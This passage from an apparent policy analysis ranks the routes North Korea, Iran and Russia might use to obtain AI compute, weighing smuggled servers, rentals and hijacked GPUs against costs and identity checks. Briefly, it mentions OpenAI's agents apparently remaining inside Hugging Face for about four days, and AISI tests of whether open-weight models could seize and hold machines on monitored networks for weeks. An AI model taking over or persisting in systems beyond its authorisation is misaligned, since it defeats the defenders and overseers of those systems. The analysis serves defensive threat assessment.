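Stricter chip controls and cloud identity checks would make buying and renting more expensive, so hijackers could hold a server for less time and still compete. If identity checks doubled the rent to $12 an hour, a $5,000 break-in would break even after four days instead of eight. OpenAI's agents may have stayed inside Hugging Face for about four days.

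But a government does not have to choose the cheapest route. At $12 an hour, job A would cost $890,000 including a front company, still less than 1 percent of Iran's announced AI budget. The price of a B300 server in China would have to rise from $3 million to about $5.5 million before smuggled chips cost as much as compute hijacked for 72 hours at a time. A state is therefore unlikely to turn to hijacking because of higher prices alone, and would have to run out of willing sellers first.

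Current rules do little to restrict small buyers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, so rules aimed at large clusters, such as the November rule, don't cover it. Identity checks on every customer, in every country, would affect small tenants much more. Even then, a state would probably try a less careful provider, a Chinese reseller or a smuggled server before it relied on hijacked GPUs. Open weights would not change that order, because they are equally useful on rented, smuggled and hijacked GPUs.

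Universal identity checks should push users toward theft most strongly when they want access to closed models. Thieves already sell other people's accounts, so a hacker banned by a provider can immediately switch from a false identity to a stolen key. A reasonable guess is that the checks would push many users of closed models toward stolen accounts and some short GPU jobs toward hijacked machines, but would move very few jobs that need GPUs for months. Nobody appears to have measured these effects.

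### Ranking the routes for each state

For the model itself, all three states should start with open weights. When a particular task needs a stronger model, the next best choice is an account on a hosted one, either stolen or obtained through an intermediary. Stealing weights is the last choice for North Korea and Iran, which would gain a few months' lead over open models at great expense. Russia has the best chance of succeeding, but it too would need to steal a model that open ones could not soon match.

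The table ranks the ways to get compute for steady work such as job A. The percentages are judgements based on each state's record and the costs above.

| State | First | Second | Third | Confidence that hijacking is not first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Smuggled servers | Rented GPUs | Hijacked GPUs | About 80 percent |
| Iran | Smuggled servers | Rented GPUs | Hijacked GPUs | About 85 percent |
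| Russia | Servers bought through third countries | Rented GPUs | Hijacked GPUs | About 95 percent |

The ranking of routes is most certain for Russia, because it has already bought thousands of suitable chips. Its hackers might use a victim's model account during an operation, but the government has little reason to run its regular AI work on hijacked machines.

Iran's order of preference is less certain. At the reported triple price, a smuggled H100 costs about $5.70 per delivered hour, almost the same as renting. Buying smuggled chips ranks first because Iranian buyers have a record of doing it and because one or two servers fit in an ordinary office. Another round of air strikes could make renting in a neutral country the better choice. Hijacking is more plausible for Iran than for Russia because Iranian hackers have already used a victim's processors as a by-product of an intrusion.

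North Korea is the most likely of the three to choose hijacking. Its hackers are skilled, advanced chips are scarce and a new accusation would do the government little harm. But it can pay for a few servers, and its hackers usually earn more by stealing cryptocurrency. Smuggling ranks above renting for North Korea because Kimsuky, its espionage group, has set up software for working privately on stolen documents, which suggests the group wants machines nobody else can inspect. This evidence is thin, and North Korea may well rent first.

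The order of preference reverses for tasks that last minutes or hours inside an intrusion already under way. Any of the three might use whatever model or GPU the victim has, because arranging a rental would take longer than the task.

### Signs that would change the ranking

At present, intruders who reach AI systems often use them for ordinary crime. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes intruders who compromised a server with access to Amazon's hosted AI models and used it to mine cryptocurrency. If investigators began finding training software and model files instead of mining software on several clusters with different owners, that would suggest hijacked GPUs had become more valuable for AI than for mining. A single case would be weaker evidence, since one intruder may only be experimenting.

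Hijacked compute would matter more if a state-linked group held a GPU cluster for weeks. A hundred H100s held for four weeks would deliver about 36,000 GPU-hours at the usual 54 percent, half of job A. A thousand would deliver 360,000, enough for any fine-tuning job discussed here. Several such cases linked to North Korea would be reason to rank hijacking first among its routes. Large files of similar size repeatedly leaving a hijacked cluster would also be a bad sign, because they could be checkpoints from a training run that is being moved between victims.

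Decoys could provide earlier warning, but most are poorly suited to it. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, posed as a powerful AI server. Such a decoy can record what intruders ask a model to do, but it cannot run a training job. Researchers would need to expose some real GPUs, under close control, to learn whether anyone wants them for training.

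AISI plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. If open-weight models could take over machines on such networks and keep them for weeks, the 72-hour assumption would be too short and hijacking would be much cheaper than it now looks. Another sign that hijacking was becoming the preferred route would be brokers and small cloud companies turning away North Korean or Iranian fronts at any price, even for one or two servers.
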